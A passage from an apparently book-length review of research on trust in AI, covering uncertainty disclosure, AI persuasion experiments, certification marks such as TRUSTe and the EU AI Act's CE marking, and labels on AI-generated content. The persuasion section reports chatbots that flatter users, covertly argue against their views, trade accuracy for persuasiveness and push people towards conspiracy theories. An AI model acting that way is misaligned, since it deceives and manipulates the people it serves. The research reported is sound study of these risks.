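Van der Bles and colleagues found that admitting uncertainty about a figure reduced trust only slightly, though people who publish figures often fear a greater loss. Their paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures, such as the number of unemployed people, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that the true number might be higher or lower. The verbal warning reduced trust in the figure and its source somewhat more than the range did, but both losses were small. A vendor could therefore report that its tool gave the same score to 94% to 97% of paired CVs without much fear of losing customers.

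Showing confidence may affect trust differently when the answer comes from an AI. *Human Trust in AI Search* found that people trusted AI answers less when highlighting showed how confident the AI was, whether that confidence was high or low. The highlighting was meant to help people tell better answers from worse ones.

Warnings can also change what people think of a system more than what they do with it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a chatbot that flattered its users and agreed with them too readily. A banner warning users about this lowered their trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had limited effect on how far they followed the chatbot's advice, which a survey of trust alone would have missed.

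### How much AI persuasion can do

Conversations with AI systems can move opinion much further than wording does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, while those told to argue with facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point.

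The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when its instructions called for facts, and 78% of the time otherwise. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. In open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody had asked for falsehoods. A website that automatically keeps the badge that sells best could likewise end up with a misleading one.

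But false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models pushed to produce more claims seem to get more of them wrong.

By 2026 AI systems were out-persuading skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and did an average of eight hours of paid research, but the AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that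 used to raise money for the charity.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, and it then did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups in the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether each claim persuaded people a little more, whether more claims gave people more chances to find one they liked, or whether the number itself served as a cue. The last possibility would fit the earlier finding that students preferred nine weak arguments to three.

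People were also poor at spotting falsehoods, even after spending a quarter of an hour considering facts and arguments. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Their discrimination, in the sense used earlier for hiring tools, was close to zero.

Persuasion can have a large effect without concealment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This doesn't prove that openness persuades people, because the open chatbot could argue from the start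 and the covert one only when the subject came up. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found a 6.3-point shift among people who had read their chatbot's secret instructions.

### From political opinions to trust in AI

Nearly all of these experiments measured political opinions or donations. Agreeing with a policy is different from relying on a machine, and an employer keeps learning about a hiring tool after buying it, if only from colleagues' complaints. We can therefore infer little from the effect sizes about how far a vendor could raise trust in its product. But the finding that people struggle to tell true claims from false ones probably applies to AI too, because claims about an AI system's accuracy are at least as hard for a layperson to check as claims about immigration or tax.

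In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could shift belief substantially in either direction. Afterwards, the people it argued towards the conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI than those it argued away from it, even though it had been less trustworthy with them. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy theories, which suggests that constraining what an AI says can protect people who cannot protect themselves.

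When people discover that an AI has manipulated them, they may also lose trust in AI in general, which would hurt honest vendors. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that shows users an AI's manipulative tactics as they talk to it. The interface made users much less likely to think the AI was acting in good faith, but had less effect on their view of its competence. Trust in AI in general also fell, even among participants who used the manipulative AI without the interface and learned about the manipulation only afterwards.

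Persuasion also depends on getting people to listen. Tadepalli, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), argues that the effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world, and Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Vendors can get a hearing more easily than political campaigns, because an employer shopping for software wants to hear their case. The employer may also object less if the vendor's chatbot makes that case than if a salesman does. Tomaino, in *From People to Prompts* (2026), found that people who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more as a result.

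The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for political opinions, which people can revise at any time before they vote, but less so for a hiring tool if the employer signed a three-year contract on the day of the sales pitch.

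## Does a certification mark tell people which AI systems deserve trust?

Employers who cannot test a hiring tool or check a vendor's claims about it can look for a certification mark instead, leaving the checking to someone with the necessary skill and access.

Certification starts with a standard, a written list of requirements. A vendor applies to an assessor, who usually charges the vendor to compare the product or the company with the standard. A vendor that passes may display the mark for a fixed period, and the assessor should check again before renewing it. The assessor can also withdraw the mark from a vendor that breaks the rules. This process can fail buyers at any step. For example, the standard may leave out what they care about, or the assessor may never check again after the first assessment.

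The best-known international standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible for what, how it assesses risks and what records it keeps. A certificate describes the vendor's management, not its product, so a well-run vendor could hold one while selling a hiring tool that predicts job performance no better than chance. Some countries also have broader trust labels for digital companies and services, such as Denmark's D-seal and Switzerland's Digital Trust Label. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that no official label for trustworthy AI has international acceptance, though the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has begun work on one.

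### A mark that makers award themselves

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Such software will have to carry the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles, to declare that it meets the law's requirements. Usually no outside expert has examined the software, though an employer might assume one has. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, makers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of high-risk use listed in the Act's third annex, including employment. In the eighth, biometrics, a maker can assess its own system if it has fully applied the official technical standards.

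The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*, a copy of another part of the Act, lists what a self-assessing maker has to do. The maker must verify that its quality management system complies with the law, examine its technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies too, and check that its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool match the documentation.

The marking still has some value, since a maker that breaks the rules risks a penalty. But on a hiring tool it will be the vendor's own declaration, not a certification mark in the usual sense, because no third party will have assessed the tool. According to the European Commission's *Article 48*, the marking includes an identification number if an outside assessor was responsible for the procedure. An employer who doesn't know this rule won't be able to tell the two kinds of marking apart.

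The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left self-assessment for hiring tools in place. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes Article 43 only for AI in products that other EU laws already cover. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for hiring tools start to apply on 2 December 2027, and most of the supporting technical standards are still unfinished. The Commission can later require outside assessment for hiring tools, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough outside assessors.

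### What a label does to trust

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, using a sample that matched the census. Labels increased survey respondents' trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high. An employer buying a hiring tool needs to know both how it handles personal data and how well it performs. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about performance were harder to settle.

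De Almeida and colleagues then ran three larger or more detailed experiments. In the first two, participants imagined applying to a company that used MyJob, a fictional AI system that decided whom to invite to an interview. Some saw a label certifying MyJob as trustworthy AI, with a short explanation, and others saw no label. Everyone then rated the system on 7-point scales. The researchers measured cognitive trust with statements such as "MyJob is competent" and affective trust with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". They also asked whether people intended to use systems like MyJob.

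Study 1 had 128 participants and Study 2 had 232, all recruited through social media and direct messages. Study 2 added a more detailed label that named seven principles of trustworthy AI from an EU expert group's guidelines. Study 3 used the detailed label with 846 people, mostly in the UK, chosen to match the British population in age, gender and ethnicity.

| Points added by the label, on a 7-point scale | Study 1, simple label | Study 2, simple label | Study 2, detailed label | Study 3, detailed label |
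|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 0.95 | 2.06 | 2.63 | 0.79 |
| Affective trust | 0.84 | 1.53 | 1.97 | 0.94 |
| Intention to use | 1.10 | 2.21 | 2.46 | 0.64 |

The label raised trust every time, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Study 2 repeated Study 1 with the same fictional tool and simple label, and the effect on cognitive trust was more than twice as large. In Study 3, which had the most representative sample, the effect was smaller than in Study 2.

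In a direct comparison, the label that named the seven principles raised cognitive trust by 0.55 points more than the label that didn't. An applicant can learn from the names which subjects the assessors were supposed to consider, but not how well MyJob did on any of them. A vendor would still have good reason to pick the longer label.

Study 3 also tested whether labels matter more when the stakes are higher. Some participants rated MyJob and a system that screened university applicants, while others rated systems that recommended music and television series. Participants said the first pair mattered more to them, but the label raised trust by about as much for both pairs, unlike in the earlier survey by Scharowski and colleagues. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people may use the label as a shortcut and assume that the certifier has already allowed for any extra risk. It would be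 dangerous for an employer to assume this about a certificate that covers only the vendor's management.

Labels can also harm products that lack them. Each participant in Study 3 rated two systems, and some saw a label on one of them. These participants rated the unlabelled system 3.92 for cognitive trust, compared with 4.21 among those who saw no label on either system. Their intention to use it was also about 0.3 points lower, but affective trust did not reliably differ. The researchers had told everyone that some AI systems have labels and that this one had none, so the lower ratings came from seeing a labelled rival, not merely from learning that labels exist. In a real market, the unlabelled system might be a good product from a small vendor that could not afford the assessment.

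De Almeida and colleagues conclude that labels are an effective way to communicate trustworthiness, but their experiments show only that labels raise trust. MyJob does not exist, so it cannot be good or bad at picking applicants. Participants in Study 3 read that a panel of experts had verified the labelled system, and if they believed this, it was reasonable to trust the system more. They would presumably have done the same if the panel had been incompetent. Neither research team put a label on a bad system to see whether people noticed, so the results do not show whether the added trust is warranted. To test whether labels help people tell good systems from bad ones, researchers would need real tools of known quality and a real certifier. They could then see whether employers who rely on the certifier's labels choose good tools more often than employers who see no labels.

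A label with several grades can lower trust as well as raise it. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants with labels that gave a low, intermediate or high grade for data security and privacy. Participants trusted products with higher grades more and would pay more for them. Before seeing any label, they trusted the products about as much as they later trusted those with the intermediate grade.

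This last result creates a problem for voluntary schemes. If people treat an unlabelled product as average, a vendor that expects the lowest grade is better off displaying no grade. The drop of 0.3 points in Study 3 suggests that buyers would penalise a missing label only slightly, even when told it was missing. Grades therefore seem likely to work best when the law requires bad products to show them.

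### When a label becomes a bad sign

How informative a label is depends on which tools get it. Suppose there are 2,000 hiring tools on the market, of which 600, or 30%, are good. A strict certifier passes 95% of the good tools it assesses and 5% of the bad ones. A lax certifier also passes 95% of the good tools, but 60% of the bad ones. In the first two rows of the table, every vendor applies, while in the third, half of the vendors with good tools don't.

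| | Good tools with the label, of 600 | Bad tools with the label, of 1,400 | Share of labelled tools that are good | Share of unlabelled tools that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict certifier | 570 | 70 | 89% | 2% |
| Lax certifier | 570 | 840 | 40% | 5% |
| Lax certifier, half the good vendors apply | 285 | 840 | 25% | 36% |

An employer who picks at random from the tools with the strict certifier's label gets a good one 89% of the time, compared with 30% if she ignores labels. The lax certifier's label raises her chances only to 40%, but it still helps her a little because nearly all the tools without it are bad. In the third case, she would do better to choose a tool with no label.

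Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the general condition from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A label should raise a buyer's confidence only if good products are more likely to carry it than bad ones. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds that a labelled tool is good = odds that any tool is good × (share of good tools labelled ÷ share of bad tools labelled)

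Before certification, the odds that a tool is good are 3 to 7. The strict certifier labels 95% of good tools and 5% of bad ones, so its label multiplies the odds by 19, to 57 to 7, which is an 89% chance that a labeled tool is good. The lax certifier also labels 95% of good tools but labels 60% of bad ones, so its label multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. If half the good vendors don't seek the lax certifier's label, only 47.5% of good tools carry it, against 60% of bad ones, and a labeled tool is less likely to be good than one picked at random.

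The same formula applies when a certifier honestly tests the wrong thing. If well-managed vendors are no more likely than badly managed ones to make accurate tools, even a certificate that identified good management perfectly would be equally likely to go to accurate and inaccurate tools. It would multiply the odds that a tool is accurate by one, so an employer looking for accuracy would learn nothing from it. In practice, management and accuracy may be connected, but finding out how strongly requires evidence beyond the badge itself.

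Even a strict certifier's label is less reliable when good products are rare. If only 5% of hiring tools were good, half the tools the strict certifier approved would be bad, because it would mistakenly approve a small share of the other 95%.

Good vendors may skip certification because it costs money and their customers already know them. A vendor with a poor product and no reputation has more to gain from a badge, especially if passing is easy. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that those who choose to take part are disproportionately the ones others would rather avoid. The usual example is insurance, where bad drivers have the most reason to buy a generous policy.

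### The TRUSTe seal

This seems to have happened with online privacy seals. TRUSTe, an American organisation, charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a seal that companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed. Edelman compared the sites on TRUSTe's membership list in January 2006 with about half a million popular sites, using safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave a separate email address to each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that came back. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. Edelman disclosed in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

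By this measure, 94.6% of TRUSTe's sites were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of sites without its seal, so a site with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without one. In terms of the formula, TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for how popular the sites were, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

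TRUSTe's member sites also appear to have got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman had no safety data from the 1990s, so he had to assume that sites that behaved well in 2006 had always done so.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study. It said that its process was rigorous, 12% of applicants failed, and every successful applicant had to change something first. It also said that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and that TRUSTe's programme tended to err towards rating companies as trustworthy while SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way. Edelman had named four bad sites on the membership list. TRUSTe replied that two had left the programme and a third was listed because of a database error.

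The 12% figure alone doesn't show whether a certifier is rejecting the right sites. If nearly all applicants are good, a certifier that rejects 12% could be catching every bad site, or it could be rejecting good sites and approving bad ones. TRUSTe had a better point about privacy, since a site can follow its published privacy policy and still send its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman answered that users treat such seals as a general sign of good business practice. TRUSTe's seal may therefore have been accurate about privacy policies and still have led people to worse websites. Employers might similarly read too much into a badge for fairness testing on a hiring tool.

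Edelman attributes much of the problem to how certifiers are paid. He writes in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that they often receive a fee for each certificate but nothing for rejecting an applicant. They also lose a customer when they withdraw a seal, and he cites a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two in ten years. TRUSTe itself reported that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had required a member to change its practices. It disputed the impression this gave, saying that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public removal of a company called Gratis Internet.

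Edelman suggests two reasons why websites may keep paying for an uninformative seal. Some users never learn that it is uninformative, and others learn slowly, so they judge the seal by the sites that carried it in the past. TRUSTe's founding members included reputable companies that preferred private certification to government regulation, and later members could profit from the good name those companies had given the seal. Websites, by contrast, can quickly find out how much a seal benefits them by showing it to some visitors and not to others. One TRUSTe customer reported that registrations went up after it displayed the seal, and a result like that gives a website good reason to renew even if the seal is uninformative.

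In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed private certifiers as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. In 2014 it brought a case against one certifier, TRUSTe, alleging that it had failed to carry out more than 1,000 annual recertifications between 2006 and January 2013, although its website promised one every year. TRUSTe had also become a for-profit company in 2008 without making its clients update privacy policies that described it as a non-profit. Its supposed non-profit status may have mattered to users. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) reports an experiment on who should certify AI, in which consumers approved of non-profit certifiers more than for-profit ones, and of governments most.

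TRUSTe settled the case for $200,000. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, prohibited the company from misrepresenting its certification process or its corporate status. TRUSTe's chief executive said the company regretted not living up to its own standards, but called the problems isolated and said it had done most of its reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Visitors who took the seal as evidence of a check within the past year were sometimes relying on a check that had never taken place, although the case does not show that the sites TRUSTe failed to recheck were bad.

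Similar gaps could matter more for AI than for a privacy policy, because vendors can update a model many times between annual reviews. An employer would need to know which version of a hiring tool the assessor tested, and whether the vendor had to report later changes. The EU's rules require a new assessment after a substantial modification, but the maker of a hiring tool would carry out both the original assessment and the new one.

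### Can a strict mark do better?

TRUSTe's failure does not show that certification is useless. TRUSTe's main competitor, BBBOnLine, belonged to the Better Business Bureau, an American network that handles complaints about businesses. Applicants for BBBOnLine's privacy seal had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of dealing with complaints and follow about three dozen rules, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. Edelman checked 287 sites with the BBBOnLine seal, and SiteAdvisor rated 284 of them (99%) as trustworthy.

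At the rate for uncertified sites, about seven of the 287 would have been bad, rather than three. The difference is in the right direction but small enough to be due to chance. It is therefore only weak evidence that strict, independent marks help buyers, and it comes from websites, not AI. The arithmetic is a stronger reason to expect that such marks could help, provided the certifier turns away most bad products.

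BBBOnLine's strict checks were slow and applicants had to queue. It reported issuing only 631 privacy certificates before it closed the scheme to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau also ran a reliability seal with around 50,000 members, but it examined them less closely, and they turned out to be somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy scheme's members. An AI certifier might face the same choice between checking a few tools properly and checking many superficially. If it checked only a few, most good tools would have no label, and employers who avoided unlabelled tools would miss them.

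Regulators could discourage certifiers from being lenient. At the time of Edelman's study, TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman suggests that certifiers that fail to take reasonable care should be liable for their worst mistakes. Less drastically, regulators could require certifiers to publish the complaints they receive, or collect the complaints themselves, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. Liability would probably make certificates more expensive and slower to obtain, but certifiers that had to pay for their errors would no longer profit from every extra customer they approved.

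Buyers would also benefit from knowing a certifier's error rates, since the value of its label depends on them. A regulator could estimate one of these rates by secretly submitting hiring tools with known defects, such as one that scores applicants at random, and counting how many are certified. This would help distinguish a certifier that passes 5% of bad tools from one that passes 60%, even though their badges could look equally convincing on a vendor's website. It would not catch a vendor that fabricates a compliance report or displays a mark without permission.

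## What do labels on AI-generated content lead people to believe?

People draw conclusions about whether content is true from AI labels, and from missing labels too. But a label only concerns the use of AI. It doesn't recommend the content as a certification mark recommends a product, and a labelled picture can illustrate a true story or a false one.

### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has required labels since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read, and those who use it must visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered depictions that could pass for genuine. Users must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public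 interest, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control. The code of practice is voluntary and gives companies practical steps for complying.

The July 2026 amendments that delayed the rules for hiring tools did not change the substance of these duties, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). But generative systems already on the market had an extra four months to comply, until 2 December 2026, and content in circulation before August needs no label, according to another law firm, Cobalt. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

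China's rules of September 2025 are broader. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) describes them as covering all AI-generated text, audio, video and images, and requiring both a visible label and hidden metadata. The rules also penalise people who remove labels or label human work as AI-generated.

### Labels, watermarks and signed metadata

A visible label is a notice such as "AI-generated" on or beside a post. Most social media platforms rely on the person uploading the content to add it.

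An invisible watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels that people cannot see but the right software can detect. A screenshot copies the pixels, so a robust watermark can survive it. The watermark is there only if the company that made the image generator built it in.

Signed metadata is a record attached to the file. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) explains the main standard, C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it. The record can include the AI tool, the author and the editing history, and a cryptographic signature lets software check whether anyone has changed it since. Genuine photographs can also carry such a record, and YouTube uses it to display the notice "Captured with a camera". But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and platforms that don't support the standard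 drop it. Some people in the study's focus groups were surprised at how easy the record was to remove.

Platforms can also run detectors, which look for traces that image generators leave, but these are less reliable on images from generators they were not trained on. So someone who wants to deceive people can use a tool that adds no marks, upload the picture without disclosing that it is AI-generated, and hope that no detector catches it.

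### When a missing label seems to mean "real"

Suppose 40 of 100 images are AI-generated and 25 of those 40 are labelled. The other 15 are among the 75 unlabelled images, so a reader who assumes unlabelled images are real is wrong about one in five of them.

She has some reason to trust unlabelled images more than before. Before labelling, two images in five were synthetic, and now only one unlabelled image in five is. But she is wrong to treat an 80% chance that an image is real as a certainty. This mistake could be serious because labels are unlikely to be missing at random. If 10 of the 40 synthetic images were meant to deceive people and their makers stripped out the metadata, the labels could cover 25 harmless images and none of those 10.

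Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that when fact-checkers' warnings appear on some false headlines, people rate unmarked headlines as slightly more accurate. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered ratings of the marked headlines by about 0.03 and raised ratings of the unmarked ones by about 0.01.

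Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which used a bright red stamp and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw "FALSE" on 12 of 16 false headlines, and another group saw "TRUE" on 12 of 16 true headlines as well.

| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
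| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

According to the instructions, headlines nobody had checked would carry no stamp, but 38% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps said afterwards that unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. Adding "TRUE" stamps cut this to 16% and eliminated the implied truth effect. It also made people less willing to share unstamped true headlines, much as certifying one AI system lowered trust in its uncertified rival.

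A "FALSE" stamp reduced willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 points, but willingness to share false headlines without a stamp rose by 6.4 points. At those rates, the stamps reduce the sharing of false headlines overall only if fact-checkers label at least about a third of them. Participants knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. On a real platform, people may assume that most posts are unchecked, so the threshold might be lower.

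### The same effect with AI labels

AI labels seem to have a similar but weaker effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Either label lowered belief that the pictured event had happened, by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by about 0.02.

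Trust rose by 0.024 for real photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and the second rise could easily be due to chance. If the labels mainly made people trust real photographs more, they helped people tell real photographs from AI images, which is the opposite of what critics fear. The experiment was too small to settle this. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two experiments with 11,044 people in total, that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic.

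### Artificial is not the same as false

Höltervennhoff and colleagues distinguished whether an image is AI-generated from whether the claim beside it is true, which most earlier experiments had not done. They showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU 24 social media posts. Half the claims were true and half were false, and within each group, half the posts had AI images and half had real photographs. One false post used a real photograph with the claim that someone had seen an unknown species in Chernobyl. A true one used an AI image to illustrate news that Lady Gaga would appear in the television series *Wednesday*.

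People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images were labeled and 82.1% of the time when they weren't. But people who saw labels in their feed were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a scale where zero means guessing, they scored 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

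The study's design may make labels look worse than they are. Since half the claims with AI images were true, an AI label did not indicate whether a claim was true, and anyone who relied on it would make mistakes. If AI images on a real platform accompany false claims more often than photographs do, relying on the label would sometimes help. It would still fail for an old photograph with a false caption, because the photograph would have no AI label.

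Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how labels affect belief. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labels reduced belief in true claims. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which disclosing AI use made scientific misinformation more credible and correct information less so. A label may also change what people think of a message without making it less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) is based on an experiment with 1,601 Americans.

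### The price of admitting it

A company that labels its own AI content may also lose some of its audience's trust. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *Transparency Without Trust* describes an experiment within a survey of 1,000 people in each of the US, the UK and Germany. Everyone saw the same product advertisement, but half were told the picture was a photograph and half were told it was AI-generated. Those told it was AI-generated rated the advertisement slightly lower, especially for its emotional appeal, and were slightly less inclined to click for more information.

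In the institute's second experiment, Germans saw six advertisements labelled either "AI-generated" or "human-generated". They found the ones labelled "AI-generated" less natural and less useful, and were less willing to look into or buy the products. The gap was smaller for innovative products and among people who already trusted AI. Since nobody saw the advertisements without a label, some of the gap may have come from the "human-generated" label making people respond more favourably.

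Some of this penalty may be deserved, even though the pictures were identical. A photograph is evidence that a product exists and looks as shown, while a generated picture shows only what the advertiser wanted people to see. The penalty is harder to defend when people can judge the content's quality for themselves. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026) reports that 817 American adults rated AI-generated portraits as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but that disclosing AI use lowered the rating.

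Suppose two vendors of hiring software advertise with equally good AI-generated pictures of happy recruiters, and only one labels its picture. The penalty falls only on the vendor that admits to using AI. Its rival avoids the penalty by keeping quiet, and may gain a little from the implied truth effect, because buyers can see that other advertisers label their AI pictures. Buyers may even think a human made the rival's picture. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when art has no label, people tend to attribute the works they like to humans, whatever the source.

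Not disclosing AI use is less attractive to an outlet if its audience is already suspicious. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Readers who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less interested in the outlet's newsletter and rated the outlet lower by a similar amount, even when it was a real photograph. Labels slightly reduced the difference. But the researchers did not control what readers believed, so people who disliked the article may have been quicker to suspect AI.

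The penalty may also depend on how common disclosure is. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Describing a profile as AI-written lowered trust only if participants thought the set mixed human and AI profiles. If that holds more widely, companies that honestly disclose their use of AI will lose the most trust while people still expect much of what they see to be human-made.

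### Why label anyway?

In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 75.7% of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% did not. This support is weak evidence that labels protect anyone, since the same people had become slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. But people may want labels for other reasons, such as to know whether a portrait shows a real person or whether an illustrator drew a picture, even if nothing about the image is false.

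Mandatory labels could also ease the honest vendor's problem. If the law requires both vendors to label their pictures and the authorities catch those who don't, neither gains by staying silent. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups trusted voluntary disclosure by uploaders least. Even if readers never see machine-readable marks, platforms and fact-checkers can use them to trace an image to the tool that made it.

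Marking genuine photographs could reduce the implied truth effect, as "TRUE" stamps did for headlines. But it would also cast some doubt on real photographs from people whose cameras cannot sign them.

Labels can also misidentify human work as AI-generated. Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI Info" after photographers and other users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. A false label on genuine footage of a crime could do more harm than a missing label on a synthetic holiday photo. That is a good reason to penalise false labelling, as China does, and to let people appeal.

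### When a labelling system misleads

A labelling system misleads people when its sponsors promote it as a guide to what is authentic despite knowing its gaps. The European Commission claims only that the rules help people recognise AI content and reduce the risk of deception. Its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen went a little further, saying, "Transparency is how we protect trust." Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026) told readers that the goal was for Europeans to know immediately whether online content was "real or fake". The rules cannot do that even if everyone obeys them, because AI-written news that an editor has reviewed needs no label, and neither does a deepfake from before August 2026.

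The Commission has a reason to correct the impression given by the newspaper's sentence, although it did not write that sentence. It also has an interest in people feeling reassured. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) quotes the code's stated aims, which include promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI.

A platform would have less excuse if it relied on uploaders to disclose their use of AI and then told users that they can tell what is real from the labels. Like the vendor with the over-read badge in the earlier example, it would be using the labels to support a conclusion they don't justify. A sentence in the help pages might not correct the misunderstanding, since many of Pennycook and colleagues' participants misread missing stamps even after reading an explanation. The platform could instead ask a sample of users what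 they think a missing label means, estimate how much AI content its labels miss, and publish both figures. If it found that a third of users took a missing label as proof of authenticity and changed nothing, it could no longer call the misunderstanding accidental.

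## Do explanations help people catch an AI's errors or only win agreement?

The usual argument for explanation interfaces is that people can spot an AI system's bad answers if they see the reasons for them. If a hiring tool rejects someone for a desk job and gives "no driving licence" as the reason, the recruiter knows to overrule it. Explanations that work this way reduce over-reliance, which means following an AI system when it is wrong. But a reason can also make a wrong answer easier to accept. Researchers have to measure agreement with right and wrong answers separately, because explanations could increase both.

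### Reasons with nothing in them

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library copying machine to let someone else go first. When that person had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason and 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine.

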